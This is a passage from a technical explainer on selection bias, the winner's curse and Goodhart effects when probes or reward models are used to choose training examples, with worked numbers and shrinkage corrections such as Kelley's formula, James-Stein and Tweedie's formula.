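At a reliability of 0.5, about 5 of the 1,000 chosen examples have a true gap below the pool's average. At 0.2, about 94 do, which is no longer negligible. If the average gap is zero in the probe's units, these examples have true gaps with the wrong sign. In a pool of preference pairs, their labels would point the wrong way, and training on them would push the model away from the property. If the average is positive, as it should be when most pairs are labeled sensibly, fewer examples have a negative true gap than the table shows.

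At a reliability of 0.5, only about 270 of the 1,000 chosen examples are among the 1,000 with the largest true gaps. The other 730 or so displaced examples with larger true gaps. Choosing at random would have found 10, so selecting with the probe is still much better than chance. The overlap is greater with a looser cutoff. At the same reliability, the top 10% by measured gap shares about 47% of its members with the top 10% by true gap.

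Although the probe misses many of the best examples, the ones it selects have an average true gap 71% as large as a perfect measurement would achieve. With a perfect measurement, the developer would choose the 1,000 largest true gaps. The true gaps have a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71, so these would average 0.71 × 2.67 = 1.88, compared with 1.33 for the imperfect probe. In general, selection with reliability ρ achieves a fraction √ρ of what a perfect ranking would. This follows from a second form of the breeder's equation in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, R = ihσ_A, where i is the selection intensity, h is the square root of the heritability and σ_A is the standard deviation of the genetic values. The fraction is 89% at a reliability of 0.8 and still 45% at 0.2.

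Low reliability therefore harms the selection less than it harms the estimate. At a reliability of 0.2, the developer gets almost half of the best achievable true gap but believes the gap is five times as large as it is. A method can choose useful training data even when its reported gaps are far too large, so evidence that the data work well does not show that the gaps are accurate.

### Exaggeration and statistical power

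Statisticians have studied the same problem in published research, where journals prefer statistically significant results. A result usually counts as significant if the estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, so significance acts as a cut-off on a noisy measurement. *The significance filter, the winner's curse and the need to shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2021) examines the exaggeration ratio, which is the size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. It proves that this ratio falls, on average, as statistical power rises, where power is the probability that a study of a real effect reaches significance. Earlier work had shown this only by simulation.

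According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a trial of median power that reaches significance is expected to overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average.

For a pool of training examples, power corresponds to the probability that an example with a given true gap makes the cut. What matters is how large the true gap is compared with the standard deviation of the errors, just as van Zwet and Cator's ratio depends on the true effect divided by its standard error. In the running example, at a reliability of 0.5, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.71 and the cut-off is 2.33:

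| True gap | Chance of making the top 1% | Mean measured gap if it does | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.55 | 5.1 times |
| 1.0 | 3% | 2.60 | 2.6 times |
| 2.0 | 32% | 2.79 | 1.4 times |
| 3.0 | 83% | 3.22 | 1.1 times |

An example with a true gap of 0.5 can pass the selection cutoff only if a very large measurement error inflates its gap. One with a true gap of 3.0 would pass without any error, so its measured gap needs little correction. The two look much alike to the developer, with measured gaps of about 2.6 and 3.2. True gaps of 3.0 are also far rarer than true gaps of 0.5.

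Van Zwet and Cator also proved that, for a fixed true effect, a stricter cut-off increases the exaggeration. An example with a true gap of 1.0 is overstated by a factor of 1.75 on average if it makes the top 10%, and by 2.6 if it makes the top 1%. But a stricter cut-off also removes many of the examples with small true gaps, whose exaggeration is worst. In a normal pool, the two effects cancel exactly, which is why the earlier result found the same proportion of error at every cut-off.

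The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, misses the true gap more than 5% of the time when examples are chosen for their large measured gaps. Van Zwet and Cator proved that, among significant results, such intervals contain the true effect less than 95% of the time when power is below about 50%. Most examples in the pool have far less than a 50% chance of making the top 1%, so coverage among those chosen falls well below 95%. At a reliability of 0.5, the interval would extend 1.39 on either side of the measured gap and would contain the true gap for 95% of all 100,000 candidates, but for only about 54% of the chosen 1,000. In nearly all the misses, the true gap is below the interval.

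### Three names for related effects

The winner's curse is the bias in the first measurement of a chosen value, and regression to the mean appears in the second. In decision analysis, the optimizer's curse is the disappointment that follows from choosing the option with the highest estimated value and expecting to receive that value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced the name.

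Writers sometimes use these terms interchangeably. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) describes the overstatement of the largest few estimates as "selection bias, or regression to the mean", while van Zwet and Cator call the same kind of overstatement the winner's curse. That name is also used in bidding. When several firms estimate the cost of a contract and the lowest bid wins, the winner has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money.

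Smith and Winkler argue that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an example in which all the options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate then exceeds the option's true value by 0.85 when there are 3 options and by about 2 when there are 30.

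Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. A simulation error had made its figures too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in a *Correction*. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation of error apart, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, and that estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At a separation of three standard deviations, the choice is right 98% of the time and the disappointment falls to 0.07.

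*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that choosing the option with the highest estimate is reasonable even though the estimate is overoptimistic. The same holds for the pool of 100,000 candidates. If every gap has the same reliability and the pool has one mean, Kelley's formula pulls all the gaps toward that mean by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The highest-ranked example would have a measured gap of about 4.4 and, at a reliability of 0.5, an expected true gap of about 2.2. It is still the best candidate on the available evidence, but a developer who prints it in a paper to show what the probe has found is showing readers a gap about twice its likely true size.

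## When the largest gaps are mostly error

In the normal model, error makes up the same share of the average chosen gap at every cut-off, and a stricter cut-off always raises the average true gap. Those results assume that the errors have the same variance for every candidate, follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to the true gaps. If a probe's errors break these assumptions, error can make up a growing share of the measured gap as the cut-off gets stricter. In the worst cases, a strict cut-off yields examples no better than random ones.

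### Noisier examples crowd the top

Suppose the true gaps in the running example still have a variance of 0.5, but the errors have a variance of 0.25 in one half of the pool and 0.75 in the other. The average error variance is 0.5, so the pool as a whole still has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.5. The measured gaps have a standard deviation of 0.87 in the quieter half and 1.12 in the noisier half.

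A cut-off of 2.37 now selects the top 1%. In the quieter half, this is 2.74 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.31% of examples exceed it. In the noisier half, it is only 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.69% exceed it. The noisier half therefore supplies 1.69 / (1.69 + 0.31), or about 85%, of the chosen examples, although the truly largest gaps are split evenly between the halves. The imbalance grows as the cut-off gets stricter:

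| Chosen | Share from the noisier half | Mean measured gap | Mean true gap | Share of the gap that is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 64% | 1.76 | 0.86 | 51% |
| Top 1% | 85% | 2.75 | 1.21 | 56% |
| Top 0.01% | 99% | 4.24 | 1.71 | 60% |

In the top 1%, examples from the noisier half have a mean true gap of 1.11, compared with 1.76 for the others. Multiplying the mean measured gap of 2.75 by the pool's reliability of 0.5 gives an expected mean true gap of 1.38, which is still too high.

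In *Making the cut*, Henderson and Newton (2013) describe the same problem for large rankings in general. Ranking by raw estimates favours units with high measurement error, while ranking by statistical significance favours those with low error. According to *Invidious Comparisons* (2020), equal variances cannot be assumed in most applications, and the best selection rule uses both the estimate and its variance.

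Probe scores for short texts are likely to be noisier, because a probe that averages over tokens has fewer to average. If token errors were independent, a 10-token response would have ten times the error variance of a 100-token one. Errors for neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would make the difference smaller. Probes also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, so errors are likely to be larger for texts such as fragments of code or languages that are rare in the probe's training data.

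So far, noisy and quiet examples have had equally good true gaps. If the noisy examples have smaller true gaps, choosing the largest measured gaps can do worse than choosing at random. Suppose half of the candidates have a true gap of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a true gap of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. The errors in each half are normally distributed with mean zero. The mean true gap is then 0.5 for a random choice, 0.62 for the top 10% by measured gap, 0.41 for the top 1% and 0.17 for the top 0.1%.

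Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this pattern for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N is like a stricter cut-off. If correct answers have a higher mean score μ_c but a smaller standard deviation σ_c than wrong answers, with μ_w and σ_w, the accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls towards zero. The turn comes at roughly

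N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

This is only a guide to the scale. For the numbers above, it gives about 7, but the pass rates for the two halves of the pool are actually equal when the cut-off selects 2.3% of each half, or one in 44.

The problem can occur even when a score ranks responses well on average. In simulations in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), best-of-N did worse than random selection when the score's errors varied most for the worst responses. The score's rank accuracy was still 0.828 in one of the conditions where this happened.

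### Heavy-tailed errors

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the probability of large values falls. Normal distributions have light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

The tail of the error distribution determines how much we can infer about the true gap from an extreme measured gap. A candidate with a true gap of 1 needs an error of 9 to reach a measured gap of 10, while a candidate with a true gap of 0 needs an error of 10. If the errors are normal with a variance of 0.5, an error of 9 is about 180 million times as likely as an error of 10, so the true gap almost certainly contributed. If the probability density of the errors falls as 1/x⁴, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely. The table also includes a Laplace distribution with the same variance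 of 0.5, whose tails fall exponentially.

| Measured gap | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,100 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 180 million | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Each entry is the likelihood of the measured gap if the true gap is 1, divided by its likelihood if the true gap is 0. With normal errors, the evidence for a large true gap keeps getting stronger as the measured gap grows. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger, and if the true gaps are normally distributed with a variance of 0.5, the expected true gap levels off at 1.0. With power-law errors, the ratio falls towards 1, which would mean no evidence, and the expected true gap falls towards the pool average.

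Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the last result in general form. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Write V for the true gap and X for the error. The theorem requires that

- V and X are independent and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that, for two independent errors, the chance that their sum exceeds a very large value is about twice the chance that a single error does;
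- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows, for some p > 1.

Then, as the cut-off t rises without limit,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

The average true gap of the chosen examples returns to the average of the whole pool. The proof relies on the error's tail being so flat that, over the range where V usually lies, the chance of the error pushing an example past the cut-off barely depends on V. The chosen examples therefore have nearly the same true gaps as the rest of the pool. Cases where V itself is very large are too rare to change the average. Subexponential distributions include power laws and the log-normal.

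A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. Suppose the true gap V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows. Then the average true gap of the chosen examples grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. Normal errors meet this condition on X, but Laplace errors don't.

The reverse case, in which the true gaps have the heavier tail, is benign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied true values and errors that both follow power laws. When the errors have the thinner tail, the correlation between the measure and the true value approaches 1 among the top-ranked candidates. An extreme measurement then usually comes from an extreme true value. A pool in which a few examples have exceptionally large true gaps could behave this way.

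These theorems describe the limit as the chosen share approaches zero, which no developer reaches. A modified version of the running example shows what can happen in a finite pool. Suppose the probe badly misreads something in one candidate in 1,000, adding 6 to its measured gap, and the reliability is 0.5 for all the others. The 100 misread candidates make up only 1% of the top 10%, whose mean true gap is 0.87. They make up 10% of the top 1%, where the mean is 1.2 instead of the 1.33 it would be without them. But they fill about 97 of the top 100 places, where the mean true gap is below 0.1. An error of fixed size isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has a similar effect at these cut-offs.

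### Later results on heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall for a true value between 0 and 1 with power-law errors, and showed that the correlation between the measure and the true value can turn negative among the top candidates. A candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to pass the cut-off than one with a high true value. With a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it, so the worst of the chosen candidates tend to have the highest measurements.

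One estimate is that when the overall correlation is 0.99, choosing less than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. This estimate relies on an approximation for small power-law errors and a bounded true value, so it does not apply to pools in general. A negative correlation among the chosen examples does not make them worse than a random sample.

Gui and colleagues studied how best-of-N selection behaves as N grows when true values are bounded and errors are independent. The average true value of the selected item approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are Laplace, and approaches the average of a random choice if they are heavy-tailed. In their simulations with N up to 512, it always declined when errors came from a Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. It did not decline with 30 degrees of freedom,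 although the theory predicts that it would at larger N.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) is more reassuring about selection from finite pools. It concludes that best-of-N avoids severe failures of this kind for a broad class of rewards, because the expected reward can grow no faster than a power of log N.

When the errors are not independent of the true values, selection can push the true value below average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors occur mostly at low true values. Stricter selection drives the true value to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. If the true values and errors are jointly normal and the true values vary more, the true value still rises with stricter selection, and a correlation between the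 two changes only how fast it rises.

Two studies of actual reward models, neither of which examined probes, suggest a milder problem than the theory does. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores of one, Starling 7B-alpha, were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a language model, though its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt and found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, picking the single best of 32 responses selects only about the top 3%, so these tests provide little evidence about selecting the top 1%.

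### What a plot of the gaps can reveal

A developer can check the tail of the measured gaps in three ways.

- **Normal probability plot:** plot the sorted gaps against the values expected from a normal distribution. A straight line indicates a normal distribution, and an upper end that bends upwards indicates a heavier tail.
- **Log-survival plot:** for each value x, plot the logarithm of the share of gaps above x. The curve bends downwards for a normal distribution, is straight for an exponential tail and flattens for a heavy one.
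- **Hill estimator:** take the k largest gaps and average log(gap / next-largest gap), where the denominator is always the gap ranked k + 1. Repeat for different values of k. With a power-law tail, the estimate settles at a positive number, which is larger for heavier tails.

Counting the gaps above a few thresholds also helps reveal misread candidates. If standardized gaps in a pool of 100,000 are normally distributed, about 2,275 exceed 2, about 135 exceed 3 and about 3 exceed 4. In the version with 100 misread candidates, about 101 exceed 4.

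*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses a tail estimate based on Hill's to decide, for each prompt, how strongly to favour high-scoring responses. The method needs no correctness labels, but without them a tail plot cannot show whether the tail comes from large true gaps, which the developer wants, or from large errors. Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

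To isolate the errors, Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the scores of responses known to be incorrect. The equivalent for a truthfulness probe would be plotting the gaps for pairs of responses that people have judged equally truthful. The true gap in these pairs is zero, so any large measured gap is error.

Strict selection can also fail when errors are light-tailed. In the earlier example where the worse half of the pool had noisier scores, every error was normally distributed, yet strict selection did worse than chance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and quality explains earlier findings that strong optimization against a reward model eventually lowers true quality, since the reward models they examined appeared light-tailed.

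Rescaling can also hide a heavy tail. If a developer passes every gap through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, the plot no longer shows extreme values. But the order of the examples is unchanged, so the developer selects the same ones.

Finally, a small sample may miss the part of the tail that matters. If one candidate in 1,000 is badly misread, a random sample of 300 graded candidates contains no badly misread candidates 74% of the time. Sampling from the chosen 1,000 would find them easily, because one in ten of those is misread. Gui and colleagues test only the top ranks, comparing their average true value with the overall average. They estimate this on half of the data, set a limit on N at the point where the top ranks' average falls below the overall average, and check on the other half whether the limit helps.

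### Errors where the selection looks

A scoring model can be accurate on average and still make large errors on the few cases selected for their high scores. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study this problem for decisions such as assigning refugees to cities. A common approach trains a model to predict outcomes, chooses the decisions with the best predictions and then uses the same kind of model to estimate the benefit. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them estimated the benefit this way.

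In the simplest example, the only decision is a number between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The benefit rises steadily to a maximum of 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data predicts the benefit well almost everywhere. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.06. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer picks a dose of 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is zero.

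Splitting the data doesn't help here because a second line fitted to new data would have the same slope and make the same mistake at the same dose. Splitting removes the winner's curse when the errors are random and average zero at every possible decision, but not when the model is consistently wrong. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for models flexible enough to describe the truth, if regularization, which keeps estimates small when data are scarce, biases the estimates for rarely observed cases.

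They also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, with employment as the outcome, and designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluations that relied on a predictive model still showed gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee assignment had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The evaluation method could have produced similar numbers even if those real gains were zero, though the simulation doesn't show that they were.

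Bastani and colleagues did not study probes, so applying this argument to probes is an inference. A probe's reported accuracy is usually measured on texts similar to its training data. The texts with the largest gaps among 100,000 candidates may include some unlike anything in that data. If the probe overestimates the gaps for certain unusual texts, those texts will collect at the top of the ranking. In the example with misread candidates, large errors affect only 0.1% of the pool and would barely change average accuracy, but the affected candidates fill nearly all of the top 100 places. A second probe trained on similar texts could make the same errors, as the second straight line does.

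The analogy is imperfect because the optimizer in the dose example can choose any dose, whereas a developer can choose only among texts in the pool. Unusual texts also matter only if the probe overestimates their gaps, since texts whose gaps it underestimates never reach the top of the ranking. How often real probes overestimate the gaps of unusual texts is unknown.

An experiment by Gui and colleagues gives some indirect support. They had a reward model called Tulu choose among up to 256 answers (N) to each of 500 mathematics problems. When Tulu saw both question and answer, its accuracy did not decline significantly as N grew. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The decline was no longer significant when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual question-and-answer format, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed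 more than the missing information. Tulu's answer-only decline was the only clear one among four reward models tested with and without the question on two sets of mathematics problems.

### Stricter filters in pretraining

Developers also use classifiers to select text for pretraining. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) scored web pages with a classifier that distinguished OpenWebText2, a collection meant to represent good text, from unfiltered pages. Six filter strengths discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of text from each filter. Average accuracy over 13 tasks first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter.

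The experiment's main strength is that the amount of training text was constant, so the decline can't come from having less data. Gao attributed the decline to Goodhart's law, in the form where selecting on a proxy also selects on the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the normal model, however, this selection reduces the gain but never reverses it. A decline requires something more, such as a loss of variety or errors that depend on the type of text.

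Gao found evidence of such errors. As the filter became stricter, the share of text resembling books stayed roughly constant until about 60% of the documents were gone, then fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts fell even earlier. The classifier apparently scored documents higher for resembling OpenWebText2, regardless of their quality, which would be frozen error. But the experiment did not measure the quality of individual documents, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the filter's errors and how much from the loss of variety. Gao tested only one type of classifier, and the error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs.

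More recent work has found similar errors in other filters. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score from a classifier meant to measure educational value. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that such classifiers favour documents that look unlike ordinary web text, even if they don't resemble the high-quality reference set. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on a test of science questions but often made the model worse at predicting the reference text itself, so whether a selection looks helpful or harmful can depend on what the developer measures.

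Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering helps when computing power is plentiful. They compared a pool of 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters throughout. They project that leaving a pool of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered would become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

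This result is much weaker evidence about error in the filters. Mohri and colleagues kept the original pool fixed, so a stricter filter left less text and the model had to repeat it more often. Even a filter that ranked every document perfectly could then produce a worse model, because the discarded documents still contain useful information. Large models benefited even from extra documents with their words in random order.

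Its relevance to alignment training is also limited, since alignment datasets are usually much smaller and developers rarely train on them for so long. Mohri and colleagues expect that false statements in otherwise normal text, such as the wrong capital for France, would still do harm. A preference pair with reversed labels is more like those false statements than like scrambled text.

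## Correcting the size of the chosen gaps

In the running example, the chosen 1,000 have an average measured gap of 2.67 and an average true gap of 1.33. Several statistical methods can estimate the true average from the measured one. They differ in what a developer has to know beforehand, such as the probe's reliability or the variance of its errors.

Shrinking every gap by the same proportion corrects the estimates but doesn't change their ranking, so the same 1,000 are chosen. The methods below can remove frozen error that the measurements share only if the developer has checked some gaps against independent ground truth.

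### Linear shrinkage

Kelley's formula is the simplest correction and an example of linear shrinkage. It needs only the pool mean and the reliability.

A developer who knows the variance of the errors, σ², can estimate the shrinkage factor from the pool itself. The James-Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, works this way. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, give a version that shrinks towards the mean. For p candidates with measured gaps d₁ to dₚ, the factor is

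1 − (p − 2)·σ² / Σⱼ(dⱼ − mean)²

or zero if this is negative. In the running example, the squared distances add up to 100,000 and σ² is 0.5. The factor is therefore 1 − 99,998 × 0.5 / 100,000, or 0.50, which is the reliability. If the developer has only measured the redrawn error and enters its variance of 0.3, the factor is 0.7 and the corrected average is 1.87 instead of 1.33.

If there are at least four candidates and the errors are normal and independent with equal variance, the estimator's corrected gaps have a smaller expected total squared error than the measured ones, whatever the true gaps are. This guarantee covers only the total, so shrinkage can still make the estimate worse for a candidate whose true gap is exceptional.

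In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) studied 1,026 experiments in which one product team compared two versions of a web service. They randomly split the users of each experiment into two halves and picked the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in the first half. The effects were generally smaller in the second half, but the largest ones hardly shrank. Deng and colleagues concluded that the true effects had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, so a correction should shrink large values by a smaller proportion.

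The correction for the largest measured gaps depends heavily on the shape of the distribution of the true gaps. If the true gaps and the errors are both normal, each with a variance of 0.5, a measured gap of 4.4 has an expected true gap of 2.2. If the true gaps instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the correction levels off at 1.0 and the expected true gap is 3.4.

### When shrinkage changes the ranking

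Shrinkage can change the candidates' order when some have noisier measurements than others. Deng and colleagues give the shrinkage factor for a value with error variance σᵢ² as τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²), where τ² is the variance of the true values. Noisier measurements therefore shrink more.

In the earlier example with unequal errors, the factors are 0.67 for the quieter half of the pool and 0.40 for the noisier half. Ranking by shrunken gap in effect sets a separate cut-off for each half. To reach the top 1%, a candidate needs a measured gap of 1.84 in the quieter half or 3.06 in the noisier half.

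| Top 1% ranked by | Share from the quieter half | Mean measured gap | Mean true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 15% | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Shrunken gap | 85% | 2.34 | 1.42 |

The new selection keeps only about 310 of the original 1,000 examples. Its average measured gap is smaller, but its average true gap is larger. To get this benefit, the developer has to estimate the error variance separately for groups that are likely to differ, such as short and long responses. The correction also reduces variety by over-representing text the probe measures precisely. That half of the data supplies 85% of the new selection, although the truly largest gaps are split evenly between the halves.

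Differences between group averages can also change the order. Suppose a medical example has a measured gap of 2.4, a legal example has one of 2.5, and the reliability within each group is 0.5. If medical examples average 0.6 and legal ones average 0, the corrected gaps are 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.5 for the medical example and 1.25 for the legal one. The new order is better only if the difference between the averages is real. If the probe overestimates the gaps for all medical text, shrinking towards the medical average preserves the error and moves more medical text to the top.

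Whether a correction is worth the trouble depends on what the developer wants to know. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish choosing an option from estimating its value. They define three quantities:

- **Selective winner's curse:** the chosen option's estimate minus its own true value.
- **Global winner's curse:** the chosen option's estimate minus the true value of the best option.
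- **Regret:** the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one.

The regret is the selective curse minus the global curse. In the table of five invented examples near the start, C had the largest measured gap, 1.3, but its true gap was 0.6, while A had the largest true gap, 1.0. The selective curse is therefore 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, the global curse is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3, and the regret is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

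Regret depends only on which option the developer picks, so a correction that preserves the order can't reduce it. In simulations of experiments, Berman and colleagues found that choosing by the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret, because it uses all the data. The best method for estimating the winner's value depended on how much the options differed. Cross-fitting, which chooses on one part of the data, estimates on another and then swaps the parts, was the least biased method when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was best when they differed by 0.8 standard deviations. Corrections also tend to make estimates more variable, so a decision-maker may not be able to say with confidence that the winner beats the current default.

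A developer who has already decided to train on 1,000 examples from one pool, all measured equally well, can therefore skip the correction. The correction matters when the developer compares pools or probes, sets a minimum true gap or reports how large the gaps are. Suppose one probe's top examples measure 2.67 above the pool mean with a reliability of 0.5, and another's measure 2.0 on the same scale with a reliability of 0.8. The second group has larger expected true gaps, at 1.6 compared with 1.33, even though its measured gaps are smaller.

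### Tweedie's formula

Tweedie's formula drops the assumption that the true gaps follow a normal distribution. It still requires normal errors with a known variance σ²:

E[true gap | z] = z + σ² · d/dz log m(z)

Here z is the measured gap and m is the density of all measured gaps, which is essentially a smoothed histogram of the pool. The last factor is the slope of the logarithm of that density. To the right of the histogram's peak the slope is negative, so the formula lowers the gap. A steep slope there means many more candidates lie just below z than just above it, so a candidate measured at z is more likely to have a smaller true gap that a positive error raised to z.

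The derivation is short. Write g for the density of the true gaps. The density m(z) adds up, over all possible true gaps t, the density g(t) times the normal density of an error of z − t. Differentiating that normal density with respect to z multiplies it by (t − z)/σ². Averaging over t therefore gives

m′(z) / m(z) = (E[t | z] − z) / σ²

and solving for E[t | z] gives the formula. The unknown density g has dropped out, so the developer needs only the measured gaps and σ². According to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, the statistician Herbert Robbins first reported the result in 1956. Robbins credited it to correspondence with Maurice Tweedie.

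A rough calculation for the running example takes four steps.

1. Count the measured gaps on each side of 2.7. About 119 lie between 2.6 and 2.7, and about 91 lie between 2.7 and 2.8.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio, log(91/119) = −0.27, and divide by the bin width of 0.1. The slope is about −2.7.
3. Multiply by σ² = 0.5, which gives −1.35.
4. Add this to 2.7. The expected true gap is 1.35.

Linear shrinkage gives the same answer because this pool is normal. The slope of a standard normal log density at z is −z, so the formula becomes (1 − σ²)·z. In a pool where large true gaps make the tail heavier, the slope is flatter and the formula subtracts less, as the online experiments required. The result doesn't depend on the cut-off. When the assumed distribution of true values and the error model are both right, the expected true value given the measurement already accounts for selection,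 as *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) notes.

The formula is least stable for the largest gaps, where the developer most needs it. In the running example, each bin of width 0.1 near 4 contains only one or two gaps. The correct expected true gap at 4 is 2.0, but the four steps give 0.5 if the bin below 4 contains two gaps and the bin above contains one, and 7.5 if those counts are swapped.

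Statisticians therefore fit a smooth curve to the counts before taking the slope. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, found that a correction of this kind sometimes failed to lower the largest estimates in real genetic data. Forcing the fitted curve to keep falling in the tail gave somewhat more consistent results.

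A wrong σ² causes a proportional error. Entering 0.3 instead of 0.5, for example, makes the correction 40% too small.

The formula is also inaccurate when the error variance differs between examples, because it uses a single σ² for the whole pool. In the example with a quieter and a noisier half, the noisy examples make the tail heavier, just as large true gaps would. If the developer uses the average error variance of 0.5, the formula gives a mean true gap of 1.54 for the top 1%. The actual mean is 1.21, and simple linear shrinkage gives a closer estimate of 1.38. Applying the formula to each half separately, with its own σ², fixes this.

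Tweedie's formula can fail when the errors aren't normally distributed. In the earlier example, the probe overestimates the gaps of 100 candidates by 6. Their measured gaps form a small peak in the histogram around 6. The slope at the peak is zero, so the formula leaves a measured gap of 6 unchanged, even though candidates with that measured gap have an average true gap of about 0.

### Probabilities near 0 and 1

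Many probes output probabilities, and errors in these estimates can't be normally distributed near 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.99, the estimate can be at most 0.01 too high. James, Radchenko and Rava (2019), in *Irrational Exuberance*, adapted Tweedie's formula to probability estimates.

One example is an investor who buys only bonds with an estimated default risk of 0.001. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that for bonds with a given true risk, the estimates average to that risk. Yet in a simulation, bonds with an estimated risk of 0.001 had a true default rate of about 0.004.

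Their method models the estimate p as a draw from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, centred on the true probability. A parameter γ controls the noise. With f as the density of all the estimated probabilities, the expected true probability is

p + γ·[ p(1 − p) · d/dp log f(p) + 1 − 2p ]

Suppose a truthfulness probe gives a response a probability of 0.98, γ is 0.03 and the density is flat. The slope term is then zero, and the corrected probability is 0.98 + 0.03 × (1 − 1.96), or 0.951. This raises the estimated chance that the response is false from 2% to almost 5%. The full method moves the estimate further towards 0.5, to about 0.94, because it minimizes the error relative to the smaller of the two probabilities. A developer estimating a group's average true probability should leave out this extra step.

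James and colleagues set γ to the value that makes a set of known outcomes most probable. For a truthfulness probe, these outcomes could be human judgements of randomly chosen responses. The method can also estimate whether the probabilities are generally too extreme or too cautious. However, this adjustment depends only on the probability, so it can't detect when the probe overrates a particular kind of text.

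In one of the simulations, with 1,000 estimates and outcomes, the average loss was 0.0116 without correction and 0.0095 with the best possible γ. Estimating γ from the outcomes gave a loss of 0.0109, so most of the benefit disappeared. A James-Stein correction tuned on the same outcomes did worse than no correction, with a loss of 0.0121. A few hundred labels may therefore not be enough to set the noise level well.

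The formula doesn't apply directly to a gap, because the difference between two probabilities ranges from −1 to 1. To correct the gap between a probe's probability and the model's stated probability, the developer can group candidates with similar stated probabilities, correct the probe's reading within each group and then recompute the gap.

### Corrections from genetics

Geneticists have long dealt with the winner's curse because they test up to millions of genetic variants for a link to a trait and follow up only the strongest links. They have developed corrections that use the estimates, their error variance and, in some methods, the cut-off for follow-up.

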